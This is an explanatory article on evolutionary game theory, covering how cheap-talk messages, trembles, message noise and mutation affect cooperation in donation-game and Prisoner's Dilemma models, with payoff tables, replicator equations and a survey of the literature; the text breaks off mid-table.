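# Noise, cheap talk and cooperation: from evolutionary games to learning AI agents

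## The game, the messages and the kinds of noise

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing, binds no one and doesn't change the payoffs of the game that follows. For example, two strangers might promise to deal fairly with each other before a single anonymous sale. Economists have mostly asked when a rational listener should believe such messages. Evolutionary game theorists instead assume that players reason little or not at all, and they study populations in which strategies that earn more become more common, because their users have more offspring or because other people copy whoever does well. They ask whether cooperation can last in such a population if its members can talk before they play.

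Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* that models of cheap talk generally assume players almost never try a strategy at random, to keep the mathematics tractable. But people make mistakes, and computer agents that learn by trial and error have to experiment. Such noise might make messages meaningless, or it might keep a population from getting stuck in mutual defection. Researchers use both "noise" and "stable" in several senses, so results that seem to conflict may concern different quantities.

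### The donation game

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the simplest version, the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, where b is greater than c, and a defector does neither. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's listed first.

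| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

By defecting rather than cooperating, the row player gains exactly 1, the cost c, whether the column player cooperates or defects. This constant gain keeps the algebra short. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, the gain can be larger against a cooperator than against a defector, or the reverse.

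The usual measure of how hard the game is for cooperators is the dilemma strength, r = c/(b − c), which is 0.5 in the table. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, Song, Shen and Han (2025) divide every payoff by b − c, so the payoffs become 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, −r for an exploited cooperator and 1 + r for a successful defector. Their simulations, and later ones by the same group, concentrate on fairly mild dilemmas. At r = 0.02 the benefit is 51 times the cost, and even at r = 0.2, which they call strong, it is six times the cost. The game in the table is severe by comparison, since its benefit is only three times the cost.

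### Messages first, actions second

Song, Shen and Han add cheap talk to the donation game by putting a round of messages before it. Both players simultaneously choose whether to announce an intention to cooperate (A) or stay silent (N). After seeing each other's choice, they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). A strategy therefore specifies what to send, what to do if the partner signals, and what to do if the partner is silent. Each of these three choices has two options, so there are eight strategies, and the three-letter codes list the choices in that order.

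| Code | Name | Sends | If partner signals | If partner is silent | Pays reasoning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | unconditional cooperator | signal | cooperate | cooperate | no |
| ACD | conditional cooperator | signal | cooperate | defect | yes |
| ADC | paradoxical cooperator | signal | defect | cooperate | yes |
| ADD | false signaller | signal | defect | defect | yes |
| NCC | silent cooperator | nothing | cooperate | cooperate | yes |
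| NCD | conditional defector | nothing | cooperate | defect | yes |
| NDC | suspicious cooperator | nothing | defect | cooperate | yes |
| NDD | silent defector | nothing | defect | defect | no |

The 2025 network model included only the strategies ACC, ACD, ADD and NDD. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, added the other four and found that leaving them out had hidden some of the ways cooperation survives.

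The last column concerns the reasoning cost k, which these models deduct in every encounter from any strategy that conditions on messages or contradicts its own message. The idea comes from dual-process psychology, which separates effortless habit from effortful deliberation. Talk is still cheap because sending a signal is free, but the reasoning cost can itself affect the results. Among unconditional cooperators, who earn b − c from one another, a false signaller earns b − k, so its advantage disappears once k exceeds c. A silent defector among the same cooperators incurs no reasoning cost and keeps the full b. Results at positive k therefore reflect the combined effect of cheap talk and a reasoning cost that applies to honest strategies that condition on messages as well as to deceptive ones.

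### Why a promise should carry no weight

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, apply two tests to a statement of intention. The statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants to make it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'm off to Eatery 2", said to a friend who wants to eat together, passes both tests.

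The promise "I will cooperate", made before a donation game, is neither self-signalling nor self-committing. The speaker wants her partner to believe it whether or not she means it, because his cooperation adds 3 to her payoff either way. If he does believe it and cooperates, she gets 2 for keeping her word and 3 for breaking it. He has the same incentive to defect if he believes her, since he would get 3 instead of 2. Theorists have disagreed about how much talk can help in a stag hunt, where each hunter wants to join the big hunt provided the other does. The economist Robert Aumann thought a promise worthless there because it is not self-signalling, while Farrell and Rabin suspected that it would help a good deal. Farrell and Rabin are confident, however, that talk would not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

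The same conclusion follows in the two-stage game without any appeal to belief. If one strategy sometimes cooperates and another sends the same message but always defects, partners can't tell them apart and so treat both alike. The defecting strategy gains c each time the other would have cooperated, and if k is zero, nothing offsets that gain.

That reasoning holds for players who meet once and care only about the payoffs in the table. Farrell and Rabin note that experimental subjects, playing for moderate stakes, often behave as though they want to cooperate if the other person does. For such people, the game is a coordination game, and a promise can help them cooperate.

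### How strategies spread

Evolutionary models replace the reasoning player with a rule for how the make-up of a population changes. The standard rule for a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − F)

Here xᵢ is the share of players using strategy i, dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes, fᵢ is the strategy's average payoff, and F is the average payoff of the population. A strategy that earns more than the average grows in proportion to its current share. In the donation game without messages, if cooperators have share x, they earn bx − c and defectors earn bx, so the equation reduces to dx/dt = −cx(1 − x). The benefit b cancels out, so increasing it does not slow the decline of cooperation. With c = 1, cooperators fall from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent in about nine units of time.

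Mutation adds a flow between strategies that ignores payoffs. Suppose each player's strategy gives way, at rate μ, to one drawn uniformly at random from the n available. The result is a replicator-mutator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − F) + μ(1/n − xᵢ)

The added term pushes every share towards 1/n. In the donation game with c = 1 and μ = 0.01, the population settles at about 0.5 per cent cooperators instead of none. A higher μ raises that figure, but never to one half, because at one half the mutation term is zero while selection still favours defectors. Some cooperation is therefore the baseline to expect under heavy mutation, even where nothing supports cooperation.

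Papers differ in how they write the mutation term. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (Balabanova, Duong and Han, 2025) writes it as −μ(nxᵢ − 1), so its μ is the rate of switching to each particular strategy and is smaller than the μ above by a factor of n. The paper also allows for copying errors. The entry qⱼᵢ of a matrix Q is the probability that a copy of strategy j comes out as strategy i, and the growth term becomes Σⱼ xⱼfⱼqⱼᵢ − xᵢF. When everyone defects and earns zero, no copying occurs in these equations, so copying errors leave universal defection as an equilibrium, whereas random replacement at any positive rate removes that equilibrium.

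Simulations of finite populations usually proceed player by player. Player i compares payoffs with some player j and adopts j's strategy with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two players' payoffs and β, which is zero or positive, is the intensity of selection. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, borrowed the formula from statistical physics, where it bears Enrico Fermi's name. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss. As β grows, players come close to always copying someone who earns more and never copying someone who earns less. The cheap-talk simulations on networks use β = 10. At that setting a player copies a neighbour who is 0.1 ahead with probability 0.73, and one who is 0.1 behind with probability 0.27. With a gap of 1, the chance of copying the worse performer is below one in 20,000.

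For a very large population and small β, Traulsen and colleagues recover the replicator equation from this rule, apart from a change in time scale. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, show that adding mutation, in the form of copying errors, to a closely related rule gives a large-population limit that differs from the standard replicator-mutator equation. A mutation rate from one model may therefore mean something different in another, even where both use the same symbol.

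### Where noise enters

Consider two conditional cooperators (ACD) who meet once. Without noise both signal, both cooperate, and each earns 2 before the reasoning cost.

A tremble is an error in carrying out an action, as when a player means to cooperate but defects instead. The trembler gains 3 and the partner loses 1. The trembler's strategy has not changed, so he behaves as a conditional cooperator again at the next meeting. The damage ends there in a one-shot game, but it can continue in a repeated one. Bladon and colleagues recall that two players of tit-for-tat, each copying the other's previous move, can end up alternating between cooperation and defection after a single slip.

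Message noise acts a step earlier. If one player's signal reaches the other as silence, the receiver defects, as ACD prescribes, while the sender cooperates and loses 1, even though both have followed their strategies perfectly. If each signal is lost independently with probability δ, two conditional cooperators average (1 − δ)(b − c) per meeting. Trembles at rate δ give the same average, so the two errors can't be distinguished by average payoffs within such pairs. Their effects differ when other strategies are involved. Unconditional cooperators lose by trembling but lose nothing to message noise, since they ignore messages. A false signaller whose signal is lost fails to fool a conditional cooperator, but if silence is received as a signal, a conditional cooperator helps a silent defector.

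Mutation replaces a player's whole strategy. A conditional cooperator may become a false signaller, for example, and remain one until its next update. Other players can copy the new strategy before then, so a single mutation may lead to that strategy taking over the population. The 2026 simulations ran on networks of 2,500 players, each of whom updated once per time step on average. At that size, μ = 0.001 produces two or three mutations per step, and μ = 0.00001 produces about one every forty steps.

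Song and colleagues call this process "exploration", or occasionally "behavioural error", and liken it to the epsilon-greedy rule in machine learning. They distinguish it from errors in perceiving signals, which their model leaves out. The complete eight-strategy study also assumes noise-free messages, so these papers study mutation but do not test whether cooperation survives misheard signals.

In machine learning, exploration is randomness that a designer builds into an agent's choices so that the agent can learn what its options are worth. An epsilon-greedy agent picks a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With two actions, the random pick is the agent's preferred action half the time, so epsilon-greedy flips the preferred action with probability ε/2, whereas a tremble of ε flips it with probability ε. Epsilon-greedy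 exploration at 0.1 is therefore comparable to trembles at 0.05. Uniform mutation among eight strategies needs a similar correction, since one draw in eight returns the strategy the player already had.

Entropy regularisation produces a different kind of exploration by adding a bonus to the learning objective, of strength η, for keeping choices random. For a single decision with known values, the best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(v/η), where v is the action's value. The agent can still choose any action, but it makes a mistake less often the more value the mistake loses. An epsilon-greedy agent, by contrast, explores at the same rate however much value it loses by exploring.

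Exploration differs from trembling even when both flip actions at the same rate. An exploring agent and its partners learn from what follows, so one experimental defection can change how both sides behave later. Exploration also only partly resembles mutation. An epsilon-greedy agent draws one random action and then goes back to acting on its estimates, while a mutant keeps a complete strategy until its next update.

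"Noise" in this literature can also mean randomness other than errors in messages or actions. At finite β, players sometimes imitate someone who is doing worse. Finite populations also drift by chance. Bladon and colleagues show that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this drift can sustain swings between cooperation and defection where the equations for an infinite population settle at a fixed point. *On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studies "noisy" social dilemmas in which the payoffs are random variables.

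### What "stabilise" can mean

The claim that noise stabilises cooperation can mean, first, that cooperators can resist invasion. The concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy makes this precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the concept to John Maynard Smith's work of the early 1970s. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if every alternative m either earns less against s than s does, or earns the same against s but less against m than s does. It is neutrally stable if the second comparison may also be a tie. When both comparisons tie, selection does not favour m, but m may still drift in by chance.

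The silent defector shows how much can hang on a small assumption. If the reasoning cost k is positive, every other strategy earns less than zero in a population of silent defectors, and silent defection is evolutionarily stable. If k is exactly zero, a conditional cooperator earns the same zero as everyone else and earns 2 on meeting another of its kind. Silent defection is then not even neutrally stable. The unused signal serves rare cooperators as a secret handshake, and *Observations on Cooperation* explains that *Observations on Cooperation* (2020)

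 ties the effect of cheap talk on equilibria to whether newcomers have such a signal available. At positive k the cooperators need company before the handshake pays: they must make up more than k/(b − c) of the partners they meet.

Cooperation can do well without resisting invasion, which is a demanding standard. It may collapse and then recover, or its average level over a long run may be higher even with the collapses included. Individual players may also change their behaviour less from one round to the next, which an engineer watching a group of agents might call stability.

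*Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) shows that rare mistakes can turn a neutrally stable cooperative strategy into an evolutionarily stable one. The same mistakes shorten the spells of mutual cooperation, so the strategy resists invasion better but each spell yields less. For repeated play between pairs, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) shows that any equilibrium can be destabilised by some sequence of mutants. Populations then move between more and less cooperative states, which makes the long-run average level of cooperation the more informative measure.

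The 2026 cheap-talk simulations separate the meanings within a single model. In one set of runs, Song and colleagues started every player as a silent defector, with r = 0.02 and k = 0.1. At μ = 0.00001, the population stayed that way and no cooperation developed. At 0.0001, cooperation came in large, slow waves separated by long stretches of defection. A rate of 0.001 shortened those stretches and gave the highest average cooperation, although each wave still ended when suspicious cooperators spread, followed by silent defectors. At 0.01 and 0.1, the shares of the strategies hardly changed, and cooperation stayed at a moderate level. Individual players were less steady than the population, since at μ = 0.1 each drew a new strategy about once in every ten updates.

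## What equilibrium theory predicts when actions or messages go wrong

Economists were studying cheap talk in evolving populations by 1990, decades before the network simulations. They usually take a population that has settled on one way of playing, add a few players who do something else, and compare what the two groups earn. The reasoning cost k is zero in this work, and in the examples below unless stated otherwise.

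### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, imagined a population stuck in a poor outcome and a mutant with a costless signal that nobody else uses. The mutant behaves like everyone else towards players who don't signal, and tries for the better outcome with players who do. In the donation game, this mutant is a conditional cooperator (ACD) in a population of silent defectors (NDD). With b = 3 and c = 1, conditional cooperators earn 2 from one another and 0 from silent defectors. If they make up a share x of the population, they earn 2x on average while silent defectors earn 0, so they spread however small their starting share.

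The signal protects conditional cooperators only until somebody fakes it. A false signaller (ADD) earns 3 against a conditional cooperator, which gets −1. In any population mix, false signallers out-earn conditional cooperators by c times the share of players who signal, so they replace the conditional cooperators and cooperation collapses. Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* describes the same two waves of mutants for a costly signal, then studies what happens when mutants never stop arriving.

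The payoffs to the row player show where the population can go next.

| | ACD | ADD | NDC | NDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ACD** (conditional cooperator) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **ADD** (false signaller) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **NDC** (suspicious cooperator) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| **NDD** (silent defector) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Once false signallers have taken over, everyone signals and silence becomes the unused message, so suspicious cooperators can recognise one another by it. They earn 0 from false signallers and 2 among themselves, so they spread until silent defectors exploit them and return the population to its starting state. The last two steps match the order in which each wave of cooperation ended in the 2026 simulations.

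Robson concluded that in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma a population can reach the better outcome only temporarily. In his main example, a coordination game, the secret handshake makes the better outcome permanent. Suppose two players each earn 2 if both choose GOOD, 1 if both choose BAD, and 0 if their choices differ. A player who gives the handshake and then chooses BAD earns 0 instead of 2 from a partner who chose GOOD, so nobody has a reason to give the handshake falsely.

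### Why it matters which messages are unused

Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, start from the fact that cheap talk can never destroy an equilibrium, because if everyone else ignores messages, the last player can do no better than ignore them too. But talk can make an equilibrium easier to leave. In the GOOD–BAD game without messages, a lone player who switches from BAD to GOOD lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. If players can send messages, but all send the same one and play BAD, nobody ever receives the other messages, so changing how they would respond to those messages does not affect their payoff. Players can therefore drift, one at a time, towards answering some unused message with GOOD. Once they would all do so, a player who sends that message and plays GOOD gets 2 instead of 1, and others follow. Once the whole population plays GOOD, no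 alternative does as well, so the population stays there.

Kim and Sobel proved this for games of common interest, where one outcome is better for both players than every other. Their population is finite, and one player at a time may change strategy, but only to a strategy that does at least as well against the current population. Without this restriction, they note, worse strategies could enter and the population might leave the efficient outcome again. For games with conflicting interests, they proved only that every efficient payoff keeps recurring. In a donation game, mutual cooperation would return infinitely often, but the population could always leave it again.

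The argument fails if every message is already in use. Schlag (1994), in *When Does Evolution Lead to Efficiency in Communication Games?*, gives an example with two words and the same GOOD–BAD payoffs. Half the population says the first word and half says the second. Players choose GOOD when their words differ and BAD when they match. The average payoff is 1.5, below the possible 2, but the population is evolutionarily stable because newcomers have no unused word with which to recognize each other. Schlag calls this "lock in". Banerjee and Weibull (2000), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*, extend the example to n words in equal use. Players then meet someone using their own word once in n times, so the average payoff is 2 − 1/n, which rises with the number of words. This pattern depends on the game having only two actions. Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary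 Dynamics*, built a coordination game with three actions in which a stable population stays well below the best payoff however many words it has.

Banerjee and Weibull show that in any equilibrium of a game with cheap talk, each pair of messages that players actually send must lead to an equilibrium of the underlying game. The donation game, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, has only one equilibrium when played once, mutual defection, so talk can't add a cooperative one.

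Free messages can still destabilize defection. Schlag's 1994 paper shows that if a symmetric game lacks common interest and has a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best whatever the partner does, adding free messages leaves the replicator dynamics without any set of states that passes even a weak test of stability. In the single Prisoner's Dilemma, which is such a game, drift causes the instability. A population of defectors who use both messages can resist conditional cooperators at first, because a conditional cooperator would lose 1 to every false signaller it met. But false signallers and silent defectors earn the same, so their proportions can drift until one message vanishes and a handshake becomes possible.

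Under conventional assumptions, cheap talk does not change whether cooperation lasts, and Song and colleagues (2025) found the same in simulations of well-mixed populations. But it does affect defection, which is evolutionarily stable without messages and loses that stability when messages are free. Their broader claim, that cheap talk has no effect on evolutionary outcomes under these assumptions because it leaves payoffs unchanged, is therefore too strong.

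In an appendix to *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin compare free signals with signals that slightly lower the sender's payoff, for players who can see a few of their partner's past actions. If signals are free and finite in number, players already in the population can send all of them, and talk makes little difference to which outcomes are equilibria. If sending a signal slightly lowers the sender's payoff, nobody sends it without a reason, so it is available as a handshake by which cooperators can recognize each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, the population then cycles from cooperators who use the handshake, to defectors who use it, to defectors who send no signal. Where defecting gains more against a defector, the handshake can start a move to lasting cooperation, because players come to rely on their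 partner's record instead of the signal. The donation game is exactly on the border between these two cases, because defecting gains c against either kind of partner.

### Trembles in a single encounter

Now let actions go wrong. Each player who means to cooperate defects with probability ε, and each who means to defect cooperates with probability ε. Partners still can't tell a strategy that sometimes means to cooperate from an impostor that sends the same messages but always means to defect, so both receive the same benefits on average. When the honest strategy means to cooperate, it pays c with probability 1 − ε. The impostor pays c only when it trembles, with probability ε. The impostor's advantage is

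(1 − ε)c − εc = (1 − 2ε)c

which is positive for every ε below one half. At one half, every action is a coin toss and intentions no longer matter.

With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, two honest players each cooperate with probability 0.9. Each gains 2.7 and loses 0.9 on average, for an expected payoff of 1.8. An impostor facing an honest player also gains 2.7 on average but loses only 0.1, so its expected payoff is 2.6, which is 0.8 higher, as the formula gives. The honest partner still loses 0.9 but gains only 0.3, for an expected payoff of −0.6.

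The argument holds however many messages there are, whatever they mean, and whoever else is in the population. Trembles don't change the dilemma strength, c/(b − c), because they multiply both the benefit and the cost of intending to cooperate by 1 − 2ε. They also give everyone an extra ε(b − c) from accidental help. Selection still favours defection, but it acts more slowly. In the replicator equation without messages, cooperators take about 11.5 units of time to fall from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent at ε = 0.1, compared with about nine without trembles.

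Trembles also lower the reasoning cost at which false signallers lose their advantage over unconditional cooperators (ACC). This threshold falls from c to (1 − 2ε)c, or from 1 to 0.8 in this example. Silent defectors have no reasoning cost, so they still earn 0.8 more than the same cooperators.

### What Selten's trembles were for

Game theorists introduced trembles, small chances that a player acts by mistake, to rule out implausible equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This doesn't require players to act in their own interest in situations that never arise. Suppose one person threatens to punish a broken agreement in a way that would hurt both sides. If the threat works, the agreement holds and the threatener never has to punish, so they lose nothing by making the threat. The pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the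 threatener would rather not punish if the agreement did break.

Reinhard Selten wanted to exclude equilibria of this kind. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he supposed that players tremble, so that at every decision each player picks every available action with at least some tiny probability. Every situation then arises with some probability, and a foolish plan for it lowers the player's expected payoff. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these perturbed games as the tiny probabilities shrink to zero. A stricter version, which Banerjee and Weibull take from Okada, requires the equilibrium to survive every possible pattern of small trembles, while Selten's requires it to survive only one.

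So perfection can only rule out equilibria that already exist. In the single donation game it rules out nothing, because defection is strictly better whatever the partner does and is therefore the only equilibrium. Even in coordination games with talk, it rules out surprisingly little. For the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, Banerjee and Weibull show that equilibria passing the strict version can have payoffs arbitrarily close to any value between 1 and 2, provided there are enough messages. Neutral stability is much more selective and allows only the payoffs 2 and 2 − 1/n.

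Perfection rules out more equilibria when players can see how a partner has treated others. In the main part of *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin adapt Selten's idea to strangers who each see a small sample of the partner's past actions. Instead of trembles, they add a few players committed to fixed behaviour, some of it random, so that every kind of record occurs. If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, permanent defection is the only perfect equilibrium. If it gains more against a defector, and players see at least two past actions, cooperation is also a perfect equilibrium. Players then cooperate with a partner whose sample shows no defections, defect after seeing two or more, and defect some of the time after seeing one. The donation game is again on the border, because the two gains are equal, and Heller and Mohlin note that it is an exception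 to their negative result. A cooperative equilibrium proved for the donation game might therefore disappear in a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs.

### Messages that arrive wrong

In *Noisy communication and the evolution of cooperation*, Bhaskar (1998) studies messages that may be received incorrectly without the sender knowing. Bhaskar concludes that every neutrally stable strategy is then efficient, which is a stronger result than any that holds when messages are always received correctly.

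The GOOD–BAD game shows how noise could have this effect. A population that plays BAD can defend itself against mutants by punishing anyone who sends an unused word. If its members respond to that word with GOOD one time in three and BAD otherwise, the sender can't earn more than 2/3, whatever she plays. As long as nobody sends the word, punishing doesn't lower anyone's payoff. With message noise, though, players sometimes hear the word when nobody meant to send it. The misheard player still plays BAD, so a listener who also plays BAD earns 1, while one who punishes averages 2/3. Once players stop punishing for this reason, mutants can use the word to recognise each other and play GOOD together.

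Noise also hurts handshakers, who occasionally hear the secret word from someone who never said it, choose GOOD, and get nothing. This loss vanishes as the noise does, which is presumably why the result concerns a limit. According to Vyrastekova's (2002) summary in *Efficiency versus Risk Dominance in an Evolutionary Model with Cheap Talk*, Bhaskar takes equilibria of noisy games and lets the noise shrink to zero. The games are finite and may be asymmetric, chance assigns each player a role, and the supply of possible messages is infinite. The infinite supply ensures that there is always a word nobody sends, and Banerjee and Weibull explain that the assigned roles rule out mixed equilibria of the underlying game.

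The result can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although its conditions don't explicitly exclude that game. A neutrally stable strategy has to be an equilibrium against itself, and in a single donation game every such equilibrium ends in defection. Message noise doesn't help honest players detect an impostor, because an impostor is as likely to be misheard as an honest player. If each signal is lost with probability 0.1, two honest players average 1.8 each, while an impostor facing an honest player averages 2.7.

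At any fixed level of noise, message errors help defectors. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, and a listener mistakes silence for a signal, or a signal for silence, one time in ten. A handshaker, who cooperates only on hearing the signal, then loses 0.1 on average when meeting a silent defector, and the defector gains 0.3. Handshakers can no longer spread from a tiny share, because they earn more than silent defectors only when they make up more than 6.25 per cent of the population. If both mistakes have probability δ, this threshold is δr/(1 − 2δ), where r is the dilemma strength. Trembles create no such threshold, since a defector who cooperates by accident does so equally often with everyone. In a single encounter, message noise therefore makes silent defection neutrally stable, which it is not when messages are free and always heard correctly.

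Noise can improve communication when the message carries information that the listener needs. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies an expert who knows some fact and advises a decision maker, but wants a somewhat higher decision than the decision maker would choose. With some probability, the decision maker receives a random message instead of the expert's. In the paper's main example, a small amount of this noise raises welfare for almost every degree of bias, and a suitable amount does as well as any communication device could, including an impartial mediator.

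They trace the idea to an example by Roger Myerson in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender dispatches the pigeon in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation holds. If it doesn't, it may have got lost or may never have been sent, so the receiver hedges. With a reliable pigeon, its absence would reveal the other situation, so the sender would always dispatch it and the receiver would learn nothing from its arrival. Because an unreliable pigeon leaves the receiver unsure, the sender is willing to stay silent in the other situation, and both sides do better.

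In a single donation game, a player earns more by defecting whether the partner is honest or lying, so no improvement in the message, with or without noise, gives that player a reason to cooperate. By contrast, the receiver in Myerson's example benefits from better information because they want to act differently in the two situations.

### When the same players meet again

In repeated play, a player who defects today may lose the partner's cooperation tomorrow, so cooperation can be an equilibrium without any messages. The best-known strategy for sustaining it is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if neither ever trembles.

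With trembles they cooperate only half the time in the long run, and this is true however rare the trembles are. The alternating defections that follow one slip continue until the next, which may restore mutual cooperation or bring mutual defection, with equal probability. Mutual defection then lasts until somebody cooperates by mistake. Over a long game the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of moves. The probability that a given player cooperates in round n is

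½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ

The tremble rate affects only how fast this falls to one half. At ε = 0.01 it is 91 per cent in round 10, 68 per cent in round 50 and 57 per cent in round 100. Trembles at that rate eventually halve the average payoff here, from 2 to 1, whereas in a single encounter they would reduce two cooperators' payoff by 1 per cent.

Tit-for-tat is also no longer a good reply to itself. A player who always intends to cooperate averages about 1.95 per round against tit-for-tat at the same tremble rate, because she doesn't retaliate when her partner defects by accident, so the accident doesn't set off further defections.

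Yet mistakes can also make a cooperative strategy more secure. Without them, tit-for-tat has a different weakness. It behaves exactly like unconditional cooperation among players who never defect, so unconditional cooperators can increase by drift until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. No pure strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is evolutionarily stable without mistakes, because some other strategy always behaves identically against it. Robert Boyd's *Mistakes Allow Evolutionary Stability in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1989) showed that a constant chance of error removes these ties in payoff. Every sequence of moves then occurs sometimes, so strategies that respond differently to any sequence will eventually earn different payoffs. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it is the strictly best reply to itself after every possible sequence. Like Selten's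 analysis, this condition covers situations that play without mistakes would never reach.

Ordinary tit-for-tat fails Boyd's condition, but a modified version meets it. In that version, a player who defects without cause cooperates through one round of retaliation. Suppose Alice defects by mistake while Bob cooperates, so she gets 3 and he gets −1. In the next round Bob defects, Alice cooperates, and the payoffs are reversed. Both then go back to cooperating. Each has earned 2 over the two rounds instead of the 4 they would have earned without the mistake. At ε = 0.01, two players using this version average about 1.96 per round, nearly twice what two ordinary tit-for-tat players get.

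Alice has to be willing to accept her punishment. If she cooperates, she loses c now but restores the partnership and receives b in the next round. If she defects again, she keeps c now but must make amends later. When mistakes are rare and another round follows with probability w, she does better to cooperate if wb is greater than c. Under the same condition, she also does better not to defect deliberately. With b = 3 and c = 1, w has to be above one third. Bob gains c by retaliating and suffers no retaliation in return, so he has no reason to spare her.

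Boyd found that unconditional defection passes the same test. Against a player who always defects, defecting is strictly better whatever the previous moves were. Mistakes ensure that any strategy that would cooperate after some sequence of moves will sometimes do so and score lower. Errors of action therefore make both cooperation and defection harder to invade, and Boyd's result doesn't determine which one a population will reach.

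The repair also depends on Alice and Bob agreeing about who was at fault. Suppose Alice cooperates but Bob sees a defection. He defects in return, believing himself justified. Alice sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, which Bob takes as a new offence because he thinks the matter was settled. They are back to alternating defections, though each is following the forgiving rule correctly. A player who could say "that was a mistake" might prevent this, and some experiments with people and language models have tested whether such messages can repair errors.

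## What recurring mutation does in a well-mixed population

When sending a message doesn't reduce a player's payoff, no strategy in the donation game is permanently safe from invasion. Honest signallers can invade defectors, and impostors can invade honest signallers. It is therefore useful to ask how much of the time a population cooperates, which depends on how often mutants arrive and how likely each is to succeed. In a well-mixed population, where every player is equally likely to meet every other, theorists can calculate this fraction exactly if mutation is rare.

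### One mutant at a time

Suppose mutation is so rare that each new strategy either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. The population then uses a single strategy nearly all the time and changes strategy only when a mutant takes over. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) explain in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that this assumption became standard partly because it makes simulations many orders of magnitude faster. An explicit formula gives the chance that a mutant takes over, so there is no need to simulate the takeover itself.

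That chance is the fixation probability, ρ. For a single mutant in a population of N players who copy one another by the Fermi rule, it is

ρ = 1 / [1 + Σₖ e^(−β(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ))]

where k runs from 1 to N − 1, β is the intensity of selection, and dᵢ is the mutants' payoff minus the residents' payoff when there are i mutants. The early terms, d₁ and d₂, appear in nearly every sum, so a strategy that does badly while rare has little chance of reaching the numbers at which it would do well. If payoffs never differ, ρ is 1/N.

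The rate of each takeover is the rate at which the mutant appears multiplied by its fixation probability. Over a long run the population enters each uniform state as often as it leaves it, and solving these balance equations gives the share of time it spends in each state. The mutation rate cancels out of these shares because halving it makes every takeover half as frequent and every stay twice as long. The method therefore describes a population in which mutation is very rare but never stops, and it can't show whether more mutation would help.

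The requirement that mutations be very rare is strict. In a population of 100, when a strategy with no payoff advantage takes over, it needs about 200 updates per player on average, or 20,000 in total. For mutants to appear one at a time, the mutation rate therefore has to be well below one in 20,000. Tkadlec and colleagues note that the rates estimated from experiments with people are far above the range in which the approximation is valid.

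### A handshake and its impostor

Take a population of silent defectors, conditional cooperators (share x) and false signallers (share y), with no reasoning cost. Scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1, and let the dilemma strength r be 0.2, so that the benefit is six times the cost. The average payoffs are:

| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Silent defector (NDD) | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator (ACD) | x − 0.2y |
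| False signaller (ADD) | 1.2x |

Conditional cooperators do better than silent defectors as long as there are fewer than five false signallers per conditional cooperator. False signallers always do better than conditional cooperators, here by 0.2(x + y).

In a very large population that follows the replicator equation, the size of the cooperative wave depends on how many liars are present when it starts. If s is the share of players who signal and q is the fraction of signallers who lie, the equations imply that q grows in proportion to (s/(1 − s))^0.2, where the exponent is the dilemma strength. As signallers grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, q rises only about sixfold. Conditional cooperators reach about 93 per cent of the population before false signallers replace them if 1 per cent of signallers are liars at the start, but never reach 2 per cent if half are.

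A wave of cooperation begins only when mutation introduces conditional cooperators. Mutation also introduces the liars who end the wave. Without liars, cooperation spreads through the population and persists.

The fixation probabilities show how these two effects balance when mutation is rare. For 100 players and β = 10 they are as follows.

| Population of | Mutant | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
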